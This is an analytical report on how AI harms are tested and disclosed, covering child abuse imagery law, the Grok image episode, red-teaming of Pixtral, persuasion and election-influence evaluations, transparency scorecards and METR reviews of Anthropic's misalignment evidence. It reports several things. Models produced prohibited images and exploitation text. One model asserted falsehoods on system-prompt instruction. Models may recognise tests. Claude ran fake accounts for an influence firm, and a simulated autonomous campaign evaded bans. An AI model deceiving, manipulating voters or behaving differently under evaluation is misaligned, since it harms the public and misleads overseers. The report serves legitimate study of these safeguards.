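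The bill already contained a power to authorise tests of software that generates child abuse images. The government explained in a memorandum published by UK Parliament that the amendment would widen this power so that regulations could give authorised people a defence to the relevant offences. Hanson (2025), the responsible Home Office minister, adds in his letter *Crime and Policing Bill* that the defence would also cover tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. He presented it to the House of Lords on 27 November (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

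As drafted, the clause doesn't protect anyone until ministers make regulations that say who may test and on what conditions. A researcher whom the regulations don't cover stays exposed to prosecution. The scheme also permits testing but doesn't require it. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners wanted the government to do more. A developer that expects bad results has little reason to volunteer, so a duty to test would probably produce more evidence. Still, there is a good argument for keeping the list of testers short, because a broad exemption could give offenders an excuse.

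US senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim proposed the PROACTIV AI Data Act in 2025. It would use voluntary standards and some protection from liability to encourage developers to search their training data for known CSAM. This would help with the first safeguard, since a company that searches its data is likely to find illegal files. The act wouldn't permit outside red-teamers to test what a finished model can produce.

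### The Grok images of early 2026

The largest public failure began in late December 2025, when X gave its users an easy way to edit pictures on the site with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Many used it to make women in photographs appear undressed, and some of the people in the pictures were children. Testers could not legally have generated those images of children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million. About 100 images in the sample would have been sexualised images of children, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. "Sexualised" is also broader than "illegal", since it can include a child in revealing clothes. Elon Musk,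 who runs xAI, said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. His statement and the estimate can both be true, because a sexualised image need not show nudity. But the Internet Watch Foundation reported that its analysts had found criminal images of girls aged about 11 to 13 that appeared to have come from Grok.

X first limited image generation on the site to paying subscribers, and in mid-January said it would stop users from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general opened its own two days later, and the European Commission did so on 26 January.

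For images of children, the main failure was in the model and the product, since xAI's policy already banned sexualising children. The generator made images that the policy prohibited, and output filters didn't stop them. The product's design made this worse by letting anyone alter a stranger's photograph in public with a few words. For images of adults, the policy was at fault as well, since X had to change its rules in January to prohibit much of what people had been doing.

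Reuters later tested the new restrictions by having reporters submit photographs of themselves and colleagues, all adults. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of the first 55 attempts, although the reporters had told it that the people pictured did not consent. The test did not directly measure how Grok handles images of children, but it showed that the restrictions weren't working reliably. Any developer could legally have run the same test before launch.

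xAI's statement about Grok 4 Fast could be true despite the episode, because a language model can refuse written requests while an image tool on the same site accepts them. But the episode shows that the public can learn little about a product that includes both from such a statement.

### Enkrypt AI's test of Pixtral

In May 2025 Enkrypt AI, a company that sells security testing and filters for AI models, published a red-teaming report on Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B, two models from the French developer Mistral. It found them 60 times more likely than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce content related to child sexual exploitation. The test also covered chemical and biological weapons, and 68% of all its harmful requests succeeded.

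Pixtral models accept images but produce only text, so the finding concerns written material such as grooming advice, not abusive images. The text-only output also made the test easier to run legally.

Enkrypt had a commercial reason to find problems, because its customers are companies worried about their models. The figure of 60 also needs care because a ratio becomes very large when the comparison models hardly ever fail, and a few more failures by GPT-4o or Claude would have cut it sharply. The 68% is more informative about Pixtral, but it combines several harms. Enkrypt chose requests designed to break the models, so neither number estimates how often ordinary users would get harmful responses.

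Mistral didn't dispute the results when they appeared. It told Euronews that it had a "zero tolerance policy on child safety", was working with Thorn on testing for CSAM, and would examine the report in detail. If Enkrypt's results are right, the failure was mainly in the models, which answered requests they should have refused, rather than in Mistral's policy. Enkrypt reached one model through Mistral's own service and the other through Amazon's, so any filters those services applied also failed.

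### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

The IWF recorded 426 reports of AI-generated CSAM from January to October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. It found 3,440 AI-generated CSAM videos in all of 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Trained analysts check each image against British law, so these counts are much better evidence that the material is illegal than an estimate of "sexualised" images.

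Hotline figures are poor evidence of the total amount of abuse material because, as ROOST points out, they reflect how much people detect and report. ROOST expects the numbers to rise as more companies get good tools, even if abuse doesn't. In the US, for example, NCMEC received more than a million reports connected with AI in 2025, and Bloomberg found that the great majority came from Amazon, which had been searching the data it collected for training. Those reports mostly reflect how carefully Amazon searched, and aren't evidence that its models had made a million abusive images.

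The IWF's totals also can't show whether a model, a product or a policy failed, because an image seldom carries a reliable record of how someone made it. The three possibilities call for different remedies. Better filters and account bans would help if most of the images came from commercial products, but they would do almost nothing if offenders made the images with open models on their own computers. In that case, the training data and the decision to release the weights would matter much more. A growing total is strong evidence that safeguards across the industry are not enough, but it can't be used to rank developers.

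### The EU ban

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has prohibited AI systems that generate CSAM, along with "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban is part of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools*. The European Commission had proposed the wider package of changes to the AI Act in November 2025, before the Grok episode. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes the ban as a response to the outrage over Grok. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, presents it as something Parliament fought for.

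Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* notes that the EU ban has three parts. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) sets out what negotiators agreed in May. Companies may not sell a system whose purpose is to create such content, or any system that lacks reasonable safety measures to prevent it. The ban also applies to those who use AI systems to make the content.

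The second part matters most for the large developers because it covers general products not designed for abuse. A policy forbidding the content is no longer a sufficient answer to a complaint. A company also needs safeguards, and evidence that they were reasonable if a regulator challenges them. Measurements like OpenAI's could provide such evidence, but they could also count against a company. A regulator might well ask whether it is reasonable to rely on a filter that misses 39% of abusive images of Black children, and the company might reply that no other developer has published better results.

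The third part has a gap because the AI Act's general definition of a "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Making abusive images at home with an open model is therefore mostly a matter for criminal law. National criminal law still determines whether a tester may create or keep an illegal image to check that a safeguard works.

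## Misinformation, elections and influence operations

In most countries a tester can legally ask a chatbot for a false news story, so outsiders can study misinformation much more freely than child abuse images. Interpreting the results is harder, because a false paragraph about an election does no damage if only the tester sees it. Even a true paragraph can do a lot of damage if thousands of fake accounts post it.

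### Four problems with one name

People use "misinformation" for at least four different problems, and each needs its own test:

| Problem | Example | Test that measures it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model makes factual errors | It gives the wrong closing time for polling stations | Factual questions with known answers |
| The model repeats false claims already in circulation | It confirms a rumour that a candidate has withdrawn | Audits that ask about known false claims |
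| The model helps someone produce disinformation | It writes posts in the voices of 50 invented voters | Harmful requests and simulated campaigns |
| The model persuades people | It talks a voter out of supporting a policy | Experiments that measure opinions before and after |

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Anthropic reports that when Mythos 5.1 answers factual questions from memory, it declines less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. This result measures factual error and doesn't show how the model would respond to a propagandist. Anthropic also found the model less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed system prompts telling it to assert something it recognized as false, if it judged the falsehood to be fairly harmless. Businesses that build on the API write their own system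 prompts, so their customers could get false answers even when the model can give correct ones.

Persuasion can work without false claims, so a fact-checker could find nothing to correct in a very persuasive conversation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which gets around their ability to reason, for example by deceiving them or exploiting their biases. Large experiments reviewed in the paper found that AI models persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of factual detail, and that personalising the message mattered less.

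### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

Persuasion was one of four risk categories that OpenAI tracked in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, alongside cyberattack, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. The company removed persuasion in version 2, dated 15 April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement that day, says the company will handle it through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

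Under version 2, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools available before frontier AI) and "instantaneous or irremediable". A severe harm is one that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria, but not which ones it fails. It adds that many of the related problems need society-wide solutions, and mentions its support for laws and technical standards for recording where content came from.

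Severity is the most obvious obstacle. A campaign that swung a national election might kill nobody and have no measurable financial cost, so a definition based on deaths and dollars would exclude it however much it damaged the country. Persuasion might also fail the "net new" test, since governments ran influence operations long before chatbots existed. Whether it meets the last criterion is more debatable. Opinions usually change slowly and opponents can respond, but an election result is hard to undo once the winner has taken office.

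Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its existing rules, rather than as the core risk it had once been. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz called the removal of persuasion the one big change he was "definitely not okay with", because covering it had been a strength of the original framework that other companies' frameworks lacked. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a research category, the label for risks that don't yet qualify for tracking but need more study. OpenAI did give that label to nuclear weapons, although it says that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting.

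OpenAI says it still studies how persuasive its models are and looks for influence operations among its users. But persuasion is not one of the framework's tracked categories. OpenAI measures those for every release the framework covers and sends the results to the Safety Advisory Group. Persuasion has no threshold in the framework, so no persuasion score can trigger the framework's safeguards or delay a launch.

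The subject returned in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a legal document published on 28 May 2026 that lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks. For CBRN weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, OpenAI sets three tiers of capability and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It does neither for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was also revising its Preparedness Framework because of Astra's ability in cyberattack. On 1 September, OpenAI was still linking to the April 2025 version.

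### Google DeepMind adds manipulation

Five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind made the opposite one. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced a critical level for harmful manipulation on 22 September 2025. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. They said the new level puts the company's earlier research on manipulation into practice.

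In that version, Google DeepMind recommended only modest security for such a model because it thought the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. OpenAI left persuasion out for similar reasons. Both companies seem to think that manipulation is slower and easier to counter than a biological attack, but Google DeepMind still tracks the risk, which has the advantage that someone has to run a test and report the result. In April 2026 it raised the recommended security one step, to a level that adds defences against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, though it still describes the manipulation threshold as exploratory.

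The threshold is also narrow. It concerns beliefs that change "over the course of interactions with the model", so it covers a chatbot that persuades its user. It doesn't seem to cover a network of fake accounts that posts AI-written messages to people who never use the chatbot.

Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro changed people's minds more than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models, and that it stayed below the alert threshold. The comparison with earlier models shows that Gemini 3 Pro added little danger, but not that the earlier models were safe.

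Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, later published the methods behind this result. Google DeepMind (2026) describes their studies as the foundation for its manipulation tests. The nine studies covered public policy, finance and health, and included 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Each participant rated a belief from 0 to 100, then either chatted with the model for at least five exchanges or turned over cards with written information. Both the model and the cards favoured one side. Participants then rated the belief again and decided whether to act on it, sometimes with real money.

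In one condition, the model was instructed to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, it was given a hidden goal but told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The model used manipulative techniques when instructed to, and it changed both beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used these techniques did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. This is inconvenient for developers, because counting manipulative techniques in transcripts is much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people. Results also differed significantly between subjects and between countries, so a test on American voters may be a poor guide to effects on Indian investors.

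These experiments have limits that developers can't easily remove. Researchers can't ethically cause participants serious harm, so they measure small changes and must extrapolate to large ones. They also count every change of mind as a success, including changes produced by good arguments.

### Anthropic's election-integrity tests

Anthropic tests for help with election abuse using 300 requests that break its usage policy and 300 harmless ones, both modelled on real use. It also runs longer conversations in which a simulated user keeps pressing. The results for four models are:

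| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai | Long conversations handled well, API | Long conversations handled well, claude.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | 99.67% | 100% | 90% | 88% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 91% | 87% |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 88% | 93% |

The single-message test can measure little further improvement, because Mythos 5.1's score is consistent with one bad answer in 300 and the model refused none of the harmless requests.

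The long conversations are more revealing, because the new model mishandled about one in ten. The claude.ai system prompt, which helped a lot in conversations about suicide and self-harm, made no clear difference here, since the scores of 90% and 88% are well within each other's margins of error (5 and 6 points). Anthropic may have written less about elections in that prompt, or the remaining failures may be hard to fix with instructions.

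Two of Anthropic's examples show what the graders had to judge. In one, a user asked for a scene in a novel with a deceptive phone call about where to vote. The model wrote the scene but left out the caller's script, explaining that the script would work just as well outside the novel. In the other, a user kept rewording a request for a list of political supporters with invented identities. The model refused each time, but in doing so it described how someone could put such a list together. A grader who looked only for the finished list would have counted the model's response as a success.

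The tests measure whether the model helps someone who wants to interfere with an election. They don't measure whether it gives voters correct information or whether its arguments change votes, so a score near 100% for "election integrity" covers less than the name suggests.

### An influence campaign run by the model

Anthropic's other test measures how much of an influence operation a model could run by itself. Its Frontier Compliance Framework sets two tiers. A Tier 1 model can automate more than half of the infrastructure work in a campaign that normally requires several sophisticated groups. A Tier 2 model can run the whole deceptive operation, including systematically choosing targets, with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships and exploit people's trust on its own, and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

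In the test, the model has to keep a campaign going for several simulated weeks across simulations of several social media platforms. It has tools to create or acquire accounts, publish posts and track how they perform. The platforms ban some of its accounts and limit how fast it can post, as real ones do. In one scenario, the model tries to depress turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate. In the other, it looks for divisions between groups in a country and writes emotional messages to inflame them.

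Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three levels of difficulty, for a total of 48 campaigns per model. Harder levels have more invented personas, more platforms and longer campaigns. Anthropic used helpful-only versions of the models because the finished models refused to take part. The table gives median scores out of 32 at the hardest level.

| Helpful-only model | Suppressing votes | Inflaming divisions |
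| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1's result fell in the Tier 2 range, but Anthropic called it inconclusive because the test appears saturated and Claude played the people being targeted. The Tier 2 definition depends partly on effects that only people can experience, such as coming to trust the model or still holding a new belief weeks later.

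Saturation is a weak reason for doubt about Tier 2. A model with a near-perfect score could as easily be well above the threshold as below it, and the test still separated Mythos 5.1 from Mythos 5 by at least five points in each scenario. The objection would be stronger if Anthropic explained why it now thinks the test is too easy to represent Tier 2, but that would mean the range it chose was wrong.

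The argument from simulated targets is stronger. A language model playing a voter may be easier or harder to convince than a real voter, and nobody can tell which without comparing the two. But this affects only the interpersonal part of the definition. A simulation can test reasonably well whether a model can run accounts, recover from bans and adjust a campaign. Anthropic accepts that the helpful-only model shows "operational capability" there. A fuller verdict would be that the model has probably met the operational part of Tier 2 and that nobody has tested the interpersonal part.

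How a company acts when it can't tell whether a model has crossed a risk threshold also matters. On biology, Anthropic and OpenAI have both treated models as past a threshold without being sure, and Google DeepMind's rules call for the same caution. On manipulation, Anthropic did not declare that its model had reached the higher tier. It says it is strengthening its safeguards while it develops a more realistic test, so the practical difference may be small. Still, if an inconclusive result has no fixed consequence, a company can avoid declaring a threshold crossed by keeping a test that can't show whether it has been.

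The finished model's refusal suggests that it would turn down a user who openly asks for a voter-suppression campaign, but a less direct user might get further. In a separate test of 112 harmful computer tasks, which included spreading harmful content and abuse at scale, Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% without added safeguards, compared with 93.75% for Opus 5. It therefore went ahead with about 16 tasks of a kind that a campaign might need.

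### How often chatbots repeat false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audits chatbots from the outside. It tests them with ten false claims circulating online, presenting each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. In August 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated the false claims in 35% of their answers, up from 18% a year earlier. Claude had the lowest rate, at 10%, followed by Gemini at about 17%.

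The apparent doubling is partly due to chatbots answering more questions. In August 2024 they declined to answer 31% of the time, and a year later they answered every question. Among the questions they answered, the share of false answers rose from about 26% to 35%. The share of all prompts on which they corrected the claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. Users in 2025 were therefore more likely to get a false answer, but also more likely to get a correct one.

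With only 30 prompts per chatbot, the ranking is also uncertain. Claude's 10% is three answers, which is consistent with a true rate between about 2% and 27% if the prompts were independent. Gemini's five answers are too close to Claude's three to rank the two firmly. The combined rate also doesn't distinguish between misleading ordinary users who ask neutral questions and assisting would-be propagandists. Developers would learn more from separate rates, because better sources could fix the first problem and better refusals could fix the second.

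Academics have challenged an earlier NewsGuard audit, which found that chatbots repeated claims from a pro-Kremlin network of websites 33% of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots with their own questions and found disinformation in 5% of answers. They thought this came mostly from a shortage of reliable sources on obscure subjects, rather than from successful manipulation of the models. The two results depend heavily on who chose the questions. NewsGuard licenses its data on false claims to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, though this doesn't make its counts wrong. The chatbots in both studies now run on newer models.

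### Experiments on persuasion

Two studies from 2026 provide some of the evidence about real people that Anthropic's simulation lacks. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are good evidence because people often tell researchers they have changed their minds without changing what they do.

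*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against participants' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

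Together, these findings suggest that AI is very good at persuading people who have agreed to a discussion, but much less good at persuading people without their noticing. This supports Anthropic's caution better than the company's own argument from saturation does. Tier 2 requires a model to change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing, and the closest experiment with real people found only a small effect. However, that experiment covered one policy, and the chatbot could try to persuade people only when the subject came up, whereas a fake friend on social media could raise it every day.

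A small effect can also matter more than a large one if it reaches enough people. Suppose a country has 10 million voters and both effects carry over fully to votes, which is unlikely. A campaign that got 100,000 people into an open conversation would change about 21,000 votes. A chatbot that half the voters used, and that covertly favoured one side, would change about 50,000. Only the company that runs the chatbot, or someone who had secretly gained control of it, could do this. Developers' safety reports mostly deal with outside attackers. To catch this kind of influence, an outside evaluator would instead have to test whether the product itself favours one side.

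### Operations that developers have found

OpenAI prefers monitoring to tests before release, so it has to show that its monitoring finds misuse. In May 2024 it reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations in three months, from Russia, China, Iran and a commercial firm in Israel. The operations used its models to write comments and articles, translate text and fix code. None of them rated higher than 2 on a six-point scale of impact, and OpenAI saw no sign that its tools had significantly increased their audiences.

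In April 2025, Anthropic described a more automated case, in which a firm that sold influence campaigns to political clients had used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts. Claude wrote text and decided when each account should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but no post went viral. The campaign was cruder than the one Anthropic now simulates, and it used a much older model.

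These reports are the best public evidence of how people have used the models, and they suggest that AI helped the early operations more by doing work for them than by extending their reach. But companies can report only the operations they detect, and careful operators are less likely to be detected. An operator who runs an open model on private computers will never appear in the reports. The low impact of the detected operations is therefore weak evidence about the impact of those that companies missed.

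### The limits of red-teaming

A red team testing for misinformation first has to agree on what is false. This is easy for the date of an election but hard for unconfirmed breaking news or a claim about the effects of immigration. Auditors such as NewsGuard avoid the problem by choosing claims that have been clearly disproved, which leaves out the disputed subjects that propagandists can most easily exploit. Anthropic's test of political bias avoids it by sending the model 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides and checking whether the model treats both alike. Mythos 5.1 did so 98.3% of the time on the API, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, partly because it had become more even-handed when users asked it to convince them of a position. A model can pass this test by arguing equally well for both sides, so one with a good score may still be very persuasive.

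Individual answers also tend to look harmless. If a campaign organiser asks for a short post by a nurse worried about hospital waiting times, the model should write it, since a real nurse might ask for the same thing, and a grader should pass it. The deception begins when the organiser asks for 200 more posts in different voices and publishes them from fake accounts. The violation rate would still be zero, because graders judge each request separately. A tester could look at the whole series of requests, but an organiser can spread them over many accounts or several companies' models.

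Most of the harm then depends on factors outside the model, such as how many accounts the organiser controls, how fast the platforms remove them and whether real people share the posts. A red team can't measure this on a live platform without deceiving the public. It can instead use simulated voters, which have the weakness Anthropic describes, or paid volunteers, who know they are in a study.

OpenAI's preference for monitoring is reasonable because a company that watches accounts can see the series of requests that a single test misses. But monitoring produces no score before launch, and outsiders can't repeat it. OpenAI could make its monitoring easier to check by publishing how long each operation it disrupts had been using its models and whether OpenAI's staff or an outside researcher noticed the operation first.

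## Scorecards, audits and legal duties to disclose

Even a careful test of one harm can't show whether a developer's whole report is complete and honest. Anyone can grade the documents that companies publish, but they have to take much of the content on trust. Reviewers with private access can compare a report with what the company knows. Laws can set a minimum that every large developer must disclose.

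### Scoring how much companies disclose

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scores 13 of the 23 companies contacted. A company gets a point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough, such as the sources of its training data, the amount of computing power used and the terms of its usage policy.

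The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney got 14.

Companies' behaviour changed less than the fall suggests. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the researchers changed the indicators and raised the standard for several. They also added xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which averaged 21.5. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop. Among companies scored in both years, Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, but Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost six or fewer. Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

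The scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the exercise. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report about themselves fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers had to gather the information on six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, themselves. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher. Part of that advantage benefits the public, because the reports can contain new information. In 2024, companies disclosed something new on an average of 16.6 indicators.

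The index measures disclosure rather than safety, so IBM's score of 95 means that outsiders can learn a lot about how IBM builds its models. Wan and colleagues found that companies ran many safety evaluations but often explained too little for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, although such overlap can inflate test scores. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and another author reviewed his work.

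### Grading companies on safety

The Future of Life Institute tries to grade what companies do as well as what they disclose. For its Summer 2026 index, seven experts read evidence on 37 indicators and gave each company a letter grade in six domains. The institute averaged the results on the American scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth zero. The table shows the overall grades and four of the domains:

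| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F |
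| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The risk assessment grade is the most relevant to safety reports, because it covers dangerous-capability tests, uplift trials and outside testing. The three leading companies all got a C+, with OpenAI slightly ahead because it ran a broader set of tests and used a more varied group of outside testers. The overall grade also covers military contracts, lobbying and whistleblower protection, so a company could greatly improve its safety reports without raising its overall grade much.

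The experts had only public material and the companies' own survey answers, so they could not confirm what happens inside the companies. The institute itself warns that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", which is a serious problem for any index that relies on them.

Each expert also decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. Readers therefore can't tell whether a C means that all seven experts thought a company was mediocre or that they disagreed sharply.

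A company's score also depends partly on whether it answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised. The four companies that didn't answer the survey took the bottom four places. They may have less to report, or they may have missed marks for work they do because they didn't answer.

### Scoring the safety frameworks

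SaferAI, a French non-profit, developed a more detailed method for grading safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues applied 65 criteria to the frameworks of 12 companies. The criteria are drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The Future of Life Institute grades frameworks under the same four headings.

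The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have reached only 52%, so the low scores partly reflect gaps in even the best existing practice. Almost none had set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept. A nuclear regulator might require the chance of a serious accident to stay below a fixed figure per year, whereas an AI developer typically promises to act if a model could "meaningfully" help someone build a weapon. Two people can read the same test results and disagree about whether a model has reached that threshold.

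AI developers may not yet be able to set honest numerical limits. Engineers can estimate accident rates from decades of operating records, but nobody has comparable records for AI-assisted biological attacks. A made-up number might look more rigorous than a frank judgement without being more accurate.

A framework is also only a plan. The method can show that a company never specified who may stop a launch, but not whether a company that did specify this follows its procedure.

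### What METR found with private access

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read the company's internal version, which included material missing from the public one, but had no other evidence. They describe the review as "relatively lightweight".

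Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about its July models and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. Capabilities keep improving, so if a model is harmless only because it can't yet do much damage, its successor may not be. Low risk is more likely to last if it comes from good training or close monitoring.

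The reviewers also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anyone compiling a scorecard from the public version would have missed this and formed too favourable an impression.

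Anthropic claims it is "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour across the board. It supports this with four arguments, drawn from its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the training its current models received and its tests of those models. Based on any one of these alone, it calls such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. It is hard to be confident in the overall claim partly because a model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could undermine both the test results and the company's reassuring experience with earlier models. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

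Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR's changes after hearing from the company were limited to wording, clarifications and some methodological details. That is reassuring about this review, but a harsher one could have stayed private, and readers would have no way of knowing.

### Two other METR reviews

Anthropic argued in its February risk report that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May, using some non-public information, and found it poorly supported. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer to one question as a "no".

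METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. So Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, even though its report hadn't established it. A reader who checks only whether an outside reviewer endorsed a report's conclusion won't learn whether the report established it.

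METR had much better access for the third review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic shared a private version of its August report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Under improved terms, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

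METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict three times while criticising its evidence or its use of a threshold. This could be leniency, but an honest reviewer could equally reach the same conclusions if Anthropic's models aren't yet very dangerous and it argues for its verdicts poorly. Only a public disagreement with a verdict would settle the question, and perhaps no case has yet called for one.

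### Four levels of assurance

"Audit" can mean anything from a week of testing to permanent access to a company's records. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Miles Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish them. It defines an audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep access to non-public information.

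At Level 1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and with limited access, much as the better external evaluators already do. At Levels 2 and 3, they see more of the company, spend longer there and rely less on what its staff tell them. At Level 4, they verify the company's conduct continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them, so governments could rely on the results for an international agreement. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

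METR's October review would fit near the bottom of this scale, because the reviewers read Anthropic's account without examining the records behind it. If the company had left something out by mistake, the reviewers would probably have missed it. The November review checked more evidence and would rank higher.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", which Jurkovic and colleagues did not have for their review. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face. An evaluator who can read internal messages and question staff can look for omissions that cannot be found by reading the report alone.

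### What the EU and California require

The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Following the EU's voluntary code of practice is one way for a company to show that it complies. As passed in 2024, the Act lets the European Commission fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show compliance in another way.

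California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Subject | EU code, safety and security chapter | California's SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
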